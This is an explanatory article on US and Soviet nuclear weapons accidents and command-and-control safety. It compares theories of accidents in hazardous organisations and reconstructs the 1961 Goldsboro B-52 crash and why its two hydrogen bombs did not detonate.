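# Nuclear Weapons Accidents and Command-and-Control Safety in the United States and the Soviet Union

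## Nuclear arsenals, the people who ran them and what counts as an accident

Nuclear weapons safety is the effort to prevent nuclear explosions and releases of radioactive material that nobody ordered. Command and control covers the people, codes, communications and sensors through which a government decides whether to use its weapons and passes on the order. After 1945 both were chiefly problems for the United States and the Soviet Union. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that the world had built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads, 53 per cent of them in the United States and 44 per cent in the Soviet Union and Russia. During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), both countries had serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and officers on duty in both received false warnings of attack.

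### The weapons

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. In most designs, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium, called the pit. When detonators fire the shell evenly from all sides, the blast squeezes the pit and starts a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses this first explosion to set off a second, much larger one. Both countries had developed thermonuclear weapons by 1953, and Vaynman and Williams (2005) put the gain in power at roughly a thousandfold.

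A bomb is a warhead in a casing that an aircraft drops. The delivery vehicle is whatever carries the warhead to its target, such as a bomber, missile or artillery shell. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can travel between the United States and the Soviet Union in about half an hour.

A warhead contains both high explosive and nuclear material, and a crash or fire can set off the high explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. A "detonation" in an American accident report therefore usually means that only the high explosive went off. The delivery vehicle adds its own hazards, above all tonnes of fuel. American crews reduced the danger with some early bombs by carrying the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserting it only when needed. Later designs sealed everything together, which made the weapon quicker to use but made safety depend entirely on its internal design.

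The United States had about 200 nuclear weapons in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives exact American figures for later years: 25,540 warheads in 1962, a peak of 31,255 in 1967, and 22,217 in 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell. The Soviet arsenal peaked later and higher, but Russia has published no comparable series. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, puts the peak at around 40,000 in 1986. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister for atomic energy, gave a figure of 45,000, which was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. The difference of about 5,000 between the two Soviet figures is larger than the entire American stockpile of 3,748 in 2023.

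Both arsenals have since shrunk. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), lists 5,420 warheads for Russia and 5,042 for the United States at the start of 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 of the world's warheads are still on ballistic missiles at high alert.

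### The organisations

In the United States, a civilian agency built the weapons and the armed forces stood ready to use them. Congress created the agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1946. A short-lived successor took over its weapons work in 1975, and the Department of Energy has done that work since 1977. Three laboratories designed the weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California competed to design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, also based in New Mexico, designed most of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires the warhead, and fitted the weapon to its missile or aircraft.

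The Strategic Air Command (SAC), a US Air Force command founded in 1946, ran the bombers and the land-based long-range missiles. The Navy ran the missile submarines. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command set up in the late 1950s, assessed warnings of air and missile attack. In principle, only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons.

Congress controlled funding and could ask difficult questions, mainly through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy until 1977 and afterwards through the committees that oversee the armed forces. At those committees' request, a panel of outside experts reviewed the whole stockpile and reported its findings in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

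The Soviet Union had counterparts to most of these bodies, but not to Congress. The leadership of the Communist Party, headed by the General Secretary, was at the top. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. The General Staff, the central command body of the armed forces, distributed authorisation codes in advance and would have transmitted the launch order. The Strategic Rocket Forces, a separate service from December 1959, operated the land-based long-range missiles.

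Two closed Soviet institutes, known by the postal codes Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, designed the warheads, much as Los Alamos and Livermore did in the United States. Other design bureaus built the missiles, and they too competed. In the late 1960s, these bureaus argued for different nuclear strategies, each suited to its own missile. Insiders called the dispute the "small civil war", and the government had to appoint a high-level commission to settle it.

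For the first decade, the Soviet weapons industry stored and assembled the warheads and would have delivered them to the troops. In 1958 that work passed to the 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry, or 12th GUMO. At first its units kept all the warheads in dedicated stores, apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, though naval crews took charge of theirs once the weapons were aboard ship. Similarly, the US Atomic Energy Commission at first held the finished American weapons, then transferred them to the military in stages. Both governments separated custody, meaning physical possession of the warheads, from authority to order their use, but they narrowed that separation as they came to want forces that could act faster.

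### The always/never dilemma

American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that "would always work if called upon", according to *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of a documentary film on the subject. They also wanted the weapons never to detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, wrote that it required military commands "to do the impossible", in a passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

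The choice of explosive shows why the two demands conflict. The conventional high explosive around a pit is powerful, but it is likely to detonate in an aircraft fire or crash and scatter the plutonium. Chemists developed insensitive high explosive, a substitute that is very hard to set off by accident. It holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs roughly one and a half times as much of it for the same push, which makes the warhead heavier. A missile with heavier warheads must carry fewer of them or fly less far, and either change weakens its ability to meet the "always" demand. The US Navy overruled its safety experts for this reason in the 1980s when it chose a warhead for its Trident II missile, as Burr (2014) recounts in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

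Coded locks raise the same difficulty. A lock that keeps a rogue officer from firing a weapon will also stop a loyal officer if the code doesn't arrive. Giving officers advance permission to fire solves that problem but restores the risk that a rogue officer will fire.

In practice, "never" meant a very low probability. In 1968 the Defense Department set two limits on the chance that faulty components would detonate a warhead before anyone gave the signal to arm it: one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. A 1990 Energy Department order defined "prevent" in its standards as "to minimize the possibility", with no absolute assurance.

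A critic and an official panel largely agree on how the United States struck the balance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of American nuclear policy, told Burr that control of the most destructive forces leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War and afterward. The experts who reported to the House Armed Services Committee praised the military's professionalism and record but concluded that Cold War programmes had put missile range, and explosive power for a given weight, ahead of safety. Defense Department policy also put operational requirements first; its stated standard was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".

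In the early decades, the Soviet Union seems to have favoured keeping warheads in storage bunkers, where they were safe from bomber crashes but slow to use. The reasons were at least partly technical. The first Soviet weapons needed specialist crews to assemble them, and the first long-range missiles could not stay ready for long. But caution did influence later designs. According to Podvig, the engineers who planned the Soviet command system around 1970 aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

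### Four kinds of failure

Nuclear mishaps have different causes and remedies, and very different consequences, but popular accounts tend to list them all together as near-disasters.

An accidental detonation is an unintended nuclear explosion caused by a fire, a crash, a lightning strike or an electrical fault. The American threshold for a nuclear explosion is low, equivalent to four pounds of TNT, and no US weapon has ever crossed it by accident. A full-scale explosion could kill a great many people, but Podvig argues that in most cases it probably would not start a war. He adds that Soviet leaders might not have responded even to a single nuclear explosion on their own soil, because they would have presumed it was a mistake. That last point rests on an interview with one veteran, Gennady Khromov, and describes how leaders expected to behave in a calm moment. Restraint would have been harder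 after an unexplained explosion near a missile base during a crisis.

The scattering or loss of nuclear material is far more common. A weapon's high explosive burns or detonates and spreads plutonium over the surroundings, or a weapon sinks in deep water and stays there. People near the site may die in the blast or fire, and the clean-up can be long and costly. Such an accident is a disaster, but it gives no government a reason to launch its weapons.

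In unauthorised use, someone with access to a weapon, whether a commander, a crew or a thief, fires it without a valid order, and the weapon works as designed. This could start a war directly, because the country under attack sees a real missile or explosion and cannot quickly tell whether the other government ordered it.

A false warning could also lead to a nuclear launch, even if no weapon malfunctions and nobody disobeys orders. A satellite, radar or computer reports missiles that do not exist, and leaders who believe the report may order a real launch in reply. The danger depends partly on how the state plans to respond. A state that plans to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded, has only minutes to find the error, while one that plans to wait for explosions on its own territory will discover the error when none occur. Podvig stresses that the same alarm is more dangerous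 in a political crisis.

American safety rules covered the first three of these dangers but not the fourth. The Defense Department's four standards required measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate arming or firing without a proper order, inadvertent arming or firing, and breaches of physical security. A president who ordered a launch because of a faulty computer would have violated none of them. The order would have been valid, and the crews would have been right to obey it.

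The American code words for reporting trouble have the same gap. The list below combines the Navy's 1978 definitions, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), with those in the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (1993) and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013).

| Code word | What it reports |
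|---|---|
| NUCFLASH | An accidental or unauthorised detonation, launch or flight that could create a risk of war |
| Broken Arrow | A serious weapon accident that could not create a risk of war |
| Empty Quiver | The seizure, theft or loss of a weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident short of an accident |
| Dull Sword | Any lesser incident |

Broken Arrow is the best known of these terms and the most often misused. The Air Force defines it as an event that poses no risk of war and involves at least one of the following: a nuclear detonation; the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon or component; radioactive contamination; the jettison of a weapon or component, as when a crew drops a bomb to save its aircraft; or an actual or perceived hazard to the public. The Defense Department's manual has two entries for Broken Arrow. One includes launches that could lead to war, while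 the other excludes events that pose any risk of nuclear war. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates disasters from possible causes of war.

A false warning is not a Broken Arrow on either reading of the term, because it involves no accident to a weapon. The official count is 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980, a figure the writer Eric Schlosser disputes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). That count therefore excludes false warnings, one of the two kinds of failure most likely to have led to nuclear war.

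### One rival's failures, or both?

The United States had an elected legislature, a press that could report a crash and laboratories whose engineers sometimes argued with the generals. The Soviet Union was a one-party state with pervasive secrecy, where no outside body had the standing to demand a safer warhead. One might therefore expect the Soviet Union to have had worse accidents and fixed safety problems more slowly.

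There are reasons to doubt that political openness makes nuclear weapons safer. The experts who reported to Congress in 1990 complained that the United States had left serious safety problems unattended, though they had been known for at least a decade. The Soviet Union never kept nuclear-armed bombers on alert in the air or on the ground, so one class of American accidents had little chance to happen there. That difference may have more to do with strategy and geography than with the form of government. Scholars who study hazardous organisations also disagree over whether any organisation, under any regime, can run such technology for decades without a serious accident.

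The evidence is also thinner on the Soviet side. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. A short list of Soviet accidents could reflect safer practice or greater secrecy. Did the failures depend on the type of regime, or did both countries have them because each had built a large, secretive military organisation and told it to be ready at all times?

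## Competing explanations of accidents in hazardous organisations

The academic argument over whether large organisations can run dangerous technology safely began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted after a small fault that its operators misunderstood. The American sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the design of the system rather than the operators, and built a general theory of accidents from the case. Other researchers replied with a more optimistic theory, and Scott Sagan then tested both theories against the record of American nuclear forces.

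### Normal accident theory

Parts fail all the time, so designers add backups. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) examines what happens when two or more small failures interact in a way nobody planned. He calls a system interactively complex if it has many hidden links that allow such interactions. Complexity is a matter of degree, since even in the most complex systems most interactions are simple and visible.

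One of his cases is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place, and it lay closer to the surface than they indicated. The wreck cut a gash just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later, when a trained fire party opened a door, three small, nearly empty gas tanks stored behind it burst. The party thought explosive gas filled that part of the ship and withdrew. The crew weren't looking for a link between a wreck on the riverbed and a fire in the engine room, because no one had designed one.

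Perrow's second condition is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little slack in time, staff or supplies. A failure can therefore spread before anyone understands it. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, change the order of work or improvise a substitute.

Perrow calls serious accidents "normal" only in the sense that, under his theory, a system with both properties will eventually have one. Such accidents may still be rare. He compares them to dying, which is normal even though each person does it only once.

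Organisations can loosen the coupling. Perrow thinks air traffic control became safer partly because better procedures and equipment reduced both the complexity and the coupling. But Sagan points out in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that modern nuclear arsenals are tightly coupled by design, because their owners want to retaliate promptly if attacked.

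### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers looked instead for organisations that did hazardous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what they had in common. The researchers assumed that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as Sagan put it (quoted in Daniel Little's *High Reliability Organizations*, 2019), and did not assume that people behave rationally.

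Leaders have to put safety first and say so repeatedly. The organisation needs redundancy, meaning duplicate equipment and people who check one another's work. Staff close to a problem need the authority to deal with it. Constant practice and a strong shared culture keep them alert, and the organisation must study its mistakes and near-misses and change its practices in response.

The two schools disagree about nearly all of these remedies, as shown in a table by Sagan that is reprinted in *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014). On authority, normal accident theorists agree that people facing a surprise in a complex system need freedom to act, but they argue that a tightly coupled system also needs central control because there is no time for local experiments. No organisation can fully satisfy both needs. The conflict is acute for nuclear forces because a missile crew with the freedom to improvise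 might also launch on its own. Training is also limited because people cannot rehearse accidents that nobody has imagined.

The evidence for high reliability theory is also weaker than it looks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that most of the systems its proponents studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a flight. Their good records are therefore weak evidence about the safety of a missile force that has to be ready to fire within minutes.

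### What Sagan added

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan drew on formerly classified American records and found many more near-accidents than scholars had known about. Nuclear weapons had looked like a good case for the optimists because their safety record seemed excellent.

Sagan also added politics to Perrow's theory, which is mostly about the structure of technical systems. He argues that the people inside any large organisation want different things. Some senior officials may care most about safety, and others about production, the size of their own unit or their next promotion. These conflicts help explain why organisations build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little from trouble.

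Blame is a large part of Sagan's explanation. After an accident, leaders have good reason to blame a junior operator, because doing so clears them of responsibility and firing someone is usually cheaper than changing the procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting their mistakes. Strong loyalty within a unit can make things worse, because members start to protect its reputation and dismiss critics. The organisation then loses information it needs to learn from. Sagan gives an example in *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book for The American Scholar. After a missile explosion in Arkansas killed a young mechanic in 1980, the Air Force soon blamed him.

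Three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 show how he tested the theories:

- At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then fired the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody had considered that Soviet intelligence might know of the warheads and misread the launch.
- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help, a serious breach of the safety rules. Before the later investigation could reveal this to higher authorities, someone altered the evidence.
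- On 28 October NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Officers discovered this only after the expected explosion failed to occur.

If high reliability theory were right, the military should have studied these incidents and changed its procedures. According to Sagan, it changed none of the relevant ones, and commands repeated the same accident-prone operations during the alert of October 1973. That is real evidence against the theory, even without a catastrophe. But Sagan picked these three incidents because they were alarming, and all of them come from one exceptional fortnight, so they show that the military could fail to learn but not how often it succeeded. Sagan's own verdict, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, was that the military performed "with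 less success than we knew" but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

Perrow welcomed the book, saying it brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Hopkins, however, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that bringing in power and group interests replaces Perrow's theory instead of expanding it. The point matters for comparing the superpowers. Both had complex, fast-acting arsenals, so Perrow's structural argument applies to both about equally, but their incentives to hide mistakes could easily have differed.

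### Why backups fail together

Redundancy is where the disagreement is easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 trials. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same trial is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

That is also the limit the Defense Department set in 1968 for a warhead in an accident, so in theory the pair would just meet it.

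Now suppose that 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire that burns through two switches. This is a common-cause failure (Perrow and Sagan say "common-mode"). Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 trials, so common causes disable both 10 times in a million. The other 99 per cent of failures still coincide by chance about 0.98 times in a million. Both safeguards therefore fail together roughly 11 times in a million, or eleven times as often as the designers calculated.

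A third safeguard barely helps if the same fire disables it too. The calculated risk falls to one in a billion, but the real risk stays at about 10 in a million, so the designers believe the system is about 10,000 times safer than it is. Backups are still worth having, because even with the shared cause, the original pair fails together only about a ninetieth as often as a single safeguard. The harm comes when people trust the calculated figure and take risks because of it. Leveson and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched it in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

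People who could each catch a mistake can also fail for the same reason. In August 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people could have checked what the missiles were, but according to Sagan in The American Scholar, each assumed that someone else would. The aircraft stood on runways for a total of more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

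Backup systems can themselves create danger. SAC kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling over the warning radar at Thule in Greenland to confirm whether an attack had begun, and one of its bombers crashed there in 1968. If a bomb had detonated in such a crash, it would have falsely confirmed a Soviet attack.

Organisations keep adding layers of safeguards anyway. Sagan thinks that they need to be seen to act after an accident, and that a new layer often brings some unit more staff and money. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* he applied the same scepticism to the extra guards that American nuclear facilities rushed to deploy after the September 2001 attacks. Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but reject the pessimistic conclusion, because redundancy is only one way to make something safe, and among the least effective. Engineers can often remove the hazard instead, for example by using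 insensitive high explosive in warheads or keeping bombs in locked bunkers rather than aboard aircraft.

### The problem of a clean record

Normal accident theory is hard to refute. A catastrophe confirms it, and if none happens, a believer can always say that one is still to come. Silvast and Kelman (2013) make this objection in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* and add that whether the theory can be falsified also depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the system. They still want engineers to continue using it, because society keeps building technology as though the theory were false.

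Leveson and colleagues use accident rates to challenge Perrow's classification. Perrow classed nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He ranked mining fairly low on both measures, though it has always been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

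Sagan replied that the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, and that near-misses are better evidence of danger. He wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". A record of 45 years without an accidental nuclear explosion rules out little except very high annual risks. If the risk had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through that period without an explosion would still have been 64 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been 10 per cent.

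Near-misses are harder to interpret than Sagan sometimes implies. As Leveson and colleagues observe, the same set of near-misses could show that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well. A near-miss supports the optimists if a safeguard designed for that kind of accident stopped it. The Tampa alarm supports the pessimists, because officers learned it was false from the absence of an explosion. Whether the organisation then fixed the fault or repeated it also helps to distinguish the theories.

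### What each explanation predicts for the two superpowers

The idea that regime type explains weapons safety has mixed support. If openness makes weapons safer, the Soviet Union should have had worse faults than the United States and kept them longer. Sagan's work on newer nuclear states gives reasons to expect this. He argues that secret, compartmentalised programmes escape thorough safety monitoring, and that without public debate nobody challenges narrow military interests. But he also notes that political leaders in democratic India did not supervise their weapons complex closely either, so openness does not guarantee close oversight.

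Distrust leads to the opposite prediction. Rulers who fear a coup have good reason to keep warheads away from their officers and to let nobody launch alone, so the Soviet Union should have had tighter custody than the United States and less risk of unauthorised use. Sagan doubts that distrust always leads to tighter control. A ruler may fear losing the ability to retaliate more than he fears his officers. Saddam Hussein, a distrustful ruler, gave security officers advance authority in 1990–91 to fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad.

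Organisational explanations predict that American and Soviet commands would both have hidden incidents, blamed junior staff, repeated old mistakes and put readiness ahead of safety when the two conflicted. Sagan, however, expects these problems to be worse outside the United States, which he treats as a "tough test" of his theory because it had a professional military under strong civilian control. High reliability theory would also apply to both countries, but it would predict good results wherever leaders prioritised safety and invested in training and learning.

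Strategic explanations attribute accidents to how each country deployed its weapons, and why. Doctrine, geography and technology determine whether a bomb is stored in a bunker or flown over a city, and how much time there is to check a warning. Sagan estimates that both superpowers had many hours in the early bomber era, about thirty minutes once intercontinental missiles arrived in the 1960s, and less than ten after missile submarines were stationed off their coasts in the 1970s. If strategic explanations are right, each country's accidents should reflect its deployments and change when the deployments change, even under the same government.

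| Explanation | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regime: openness | Outsiders expose faults and force repairs | Faults stay hidden and last longer |
| Regime: distrust of officers | Looser custody, more risk of unauthorised use | Tighter custody, less risk of unauthorised use |
| Organisation | Hidden incidents, blame for junior staff, repeated mistakes | Much the same, or worse where oversight is weaker |
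| Strategy | Accidents concentrated among bombers on alert | Few bomber accidents, more with missiles and submarines |

Some facts fit more than one explanation. The Soviet Union could have kept warheads in separate stores because the party distrusted its officers, or because early weapons needed specialists to assemble them. Timing can help to separate the two explanations. If the reason was technical, the stores should have emptied as the weapons improved, whereas distrust should have led the party to keep the warheads apart long after this was technically necessary, or to find another way to control them.

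## How a bomb is kept from detonating by accident: Goldsboro and the redesign of US warheads

Once an aircraft breaks up, whether its bombs detonate depends on how engineers built and wired them, because guards, codes and checklists can no longer help. The closest documented call with American bombs happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, a few years after American engineers had given up the simplest safety measure available to them.

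### From separate cores to sealed warheads

That measure was to keep the bomb incomplete. Crews stored the core of an early bomb in a protective container called a birdcage and usually inserted it into the bomb during flight. A crash before then could detonate the high explosive and kill people nearby, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because no complete weapon existed until the crew inserted the core.

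Wolfgang (2012) lists the drawbacks of separate cores in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. They were hard to keep track of and exposed workers to more radiation, and a crew could make a mistake while inserting one in mid-air. Nobody could insert a core into a missile warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, manufacturers therefore sealed the nuclear material inside the explosive at the factory. The weapon was then always complete, and only switches kept electrical energy away from its detonators.

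Officials were confident in those switches. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wrote that "four separate control mechanisms" made an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could still detonate the ordinary explosive and scatter plutonium far beyond the site. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, published these papers in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

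Engineers were less sure. A 1959 Sandia study called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", but nobody knew the percentages. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes two early attempts to estimate them. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and so allowed a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. The other study, of weapons loaded onto aircraft, put the chance of a detonation within a decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. Within a few years, official estimates had ranged from almost zero to certainty. The estimate of 100 per cent was wrong, since no such detonation happened.

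### What one-point safety covers

A bullet, a fire or a hard landing is likely to set off a bomb's explosive shell at one spot instead of evenly from all sides, which compresses the core poorly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a blast has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The historian of science Alex Wellerstein writes in *The final switch* (2013) that some American designs did not meet this standard. He also explains why one-point safety has little bearing on Goldsboro.

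One-point safety protects against a nuclear explosion when the high explosive detonates unevenly. It doesn't help if the weapon's own electrical system sends the firing signal to all the detonators, because the explosive then detonates evenly and the bomb gives its full yield. It also doesn't stop the high explosive from scattering plutonium.

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, reported that designers had to evaluate accidental detonation at several points at once, but that nobody had yet developed a design requirement for it in accident conditions.

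### The night of 24 January 1961

The B-52 over North Carolina was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs because SAC kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Sandia sent H. D. Bickelman to help investigate the crash. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) describes what happened to the aircraft and to each bomb.

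During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. Controllers told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off the excess fuel, but the hole widened and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot headed for the base, lost control while testing the aircraft's handling at about 10,000 feet, and ordered the crew out. The abandoned aircraft broke apart, and both bombs fell out. Five of the eight people aboard survived. They reported that when they left the aircraft, both bombs were still aboard and every switch was on "safe".

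In wartime, a Mark 39 would have gone through these steps:

1. The crew pulled out its safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit, and used a 28-volt signal to turn a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm".
2. As the bomb left the aircraft, rods pulled out of its casing. This triggered a pulse generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. A parachute opened.
3. After the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed. Current could now pass through the arm/safe switch and close a second switch, which connected the high-voltage circuit.
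4. When the timer ran out, a high-voltage battery fired and charged the firing unit.
5. The impact crushed a contact in the nose, and the firing unit discharged into the detonators.

Bomb 1 went through nearly all of this sequence without any action by the crew. The aircraft's breakup pulled the lanyard much as a crew member would have, and the pins came out cleanly, followed by the rods. Both batteries fired, the timer ran to the end, and the parachute lowered the bomb into a field, where it stood upright with its nose 18 inches into the soil and the parachute hanging in the trees. Because the arm/safe switch had stayed on "safe", the second switch never closed, and the firing unit had no charge when the nose hit the ground.

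Bomb 2 left the aircraft later, at an altitude Bickelman estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Its pins and rods also came out, and its low-voltage battery fired. Its parachute did not open, and the investigators could not explain why. The bomb hit the ground at high speed after the timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, so the high-voltage battery never fired.

| Part | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
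| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran all 42 seconds | Ran 12–15 seconds |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Read "arm", but contacts never closed |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Firing unit | No charge | No charge |

Diggers found the second bomb's arm/safe switch days later, deep in the mud. Jack ReVelle, a bomb disposal officer at the site, recalled half a century later that his sergeant had told him it was on "arm". But the crash had turned the indicator without arming the bomb. When engineers opened the switch, they found that its rotating wafers had come away from the contacts, which had never moved to the armed position.

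Bomb 2 had no high-voltage power, so it could not have fired even with a working switch in the armed position. A somewhat earlier release would not have changed this, because a Mark 39 without a parachute had to fall from at least 35,000 feet for its timer to finish. From 9,000 feet, roughly where the aircraft broke up, it would have hit the ground after about 24 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Bomb 1's parachute softened its landing and also slowed its fall enough for the timer to finish.

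Searchers found the explosive core assembly of bomb 2 about 20 feet down. They never found the bomb's secondary, the part that produces the larger thermonuclear explosion, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

### Conflicting accounts and press errors

A 1987 review by the Sandia engineer R. N. Brodie, quoted by Wellerstein, contradicts the 1961 findings. Brodie wrote that the breakup pulled the pin from only one of the bombs and that the other's high explosive detonated on impact. Bickelman's version is more reliable on both points. He wrote within weeks of the crash, and the recovery team had dug up the second bomb's explosive assembly and found that it had not detonated. People at the site had at first assumed from the crater, five feet deep and nine feet across, that the explosive had gone off, and Brodie may have repeated that assumption.

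The National Security Archive revised its text two days after publishing it and now describes bomb 2 as "not close to detonation". Some press accounts say that bomb 2 was the one that nearly detonated. Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) reprinted a summary saying the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the switch contacts, and Trench Art's *Too Damn Close* repeats the claim. The Archive's text still names the wrong switch for bomb 1, crediting the T-249, a control panel in the aircraft, instead of the switch inside the bomb that stopped it from detonating.

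Each bomb had a yield of 3.8 megatons (equivalent to 3.8 million tons of TNT), which many writers round to four. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives 24 megatons, an error that goes back to a 1962 account by the physicist Ralph Lapp. *B-52 Crash Nearly Caused Nuclear Explosion Over North Carolina* (2013) equates four megatons with four million pounds of dynamite, which is too low by a factor of about 2,000. The bombs were sealed weapons with the nuclear material inside, although *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes them as lacking their nuclear capsules.

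### How close was it?

Nobody seriously disputes that bomb 1 would have exploded at full yield if its arm/safe switch had been closed, but people disagree about how likely the switch was to close.

Bickelman wrote that the safety features had behaved normally and that the primary safety device had worked. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, was more critical in a 1969 memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". By his count, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had defeated three of them. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and "a major catastrophe", as Weaver quotes him. Jones wrote the memo to correct a popular account that had exaggerated the yield, but he still concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", as quoted in The Christian Science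 Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

In an online discussion, *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, a sceptic replies that the switch could not turn by itself, because two crew members had to use separate controls to send it aircraft power at the right voltage and for long enough. This is a fair description of an intact B-52, but it applies much less well to one that is breaking up, because the switch's small motor would turn whether the 28 volts came from the crew or from a damaged cable. Brodie asked how anyone could guarantee that a wire perhaps tens of feet long would never touch a live one in a violent accident.

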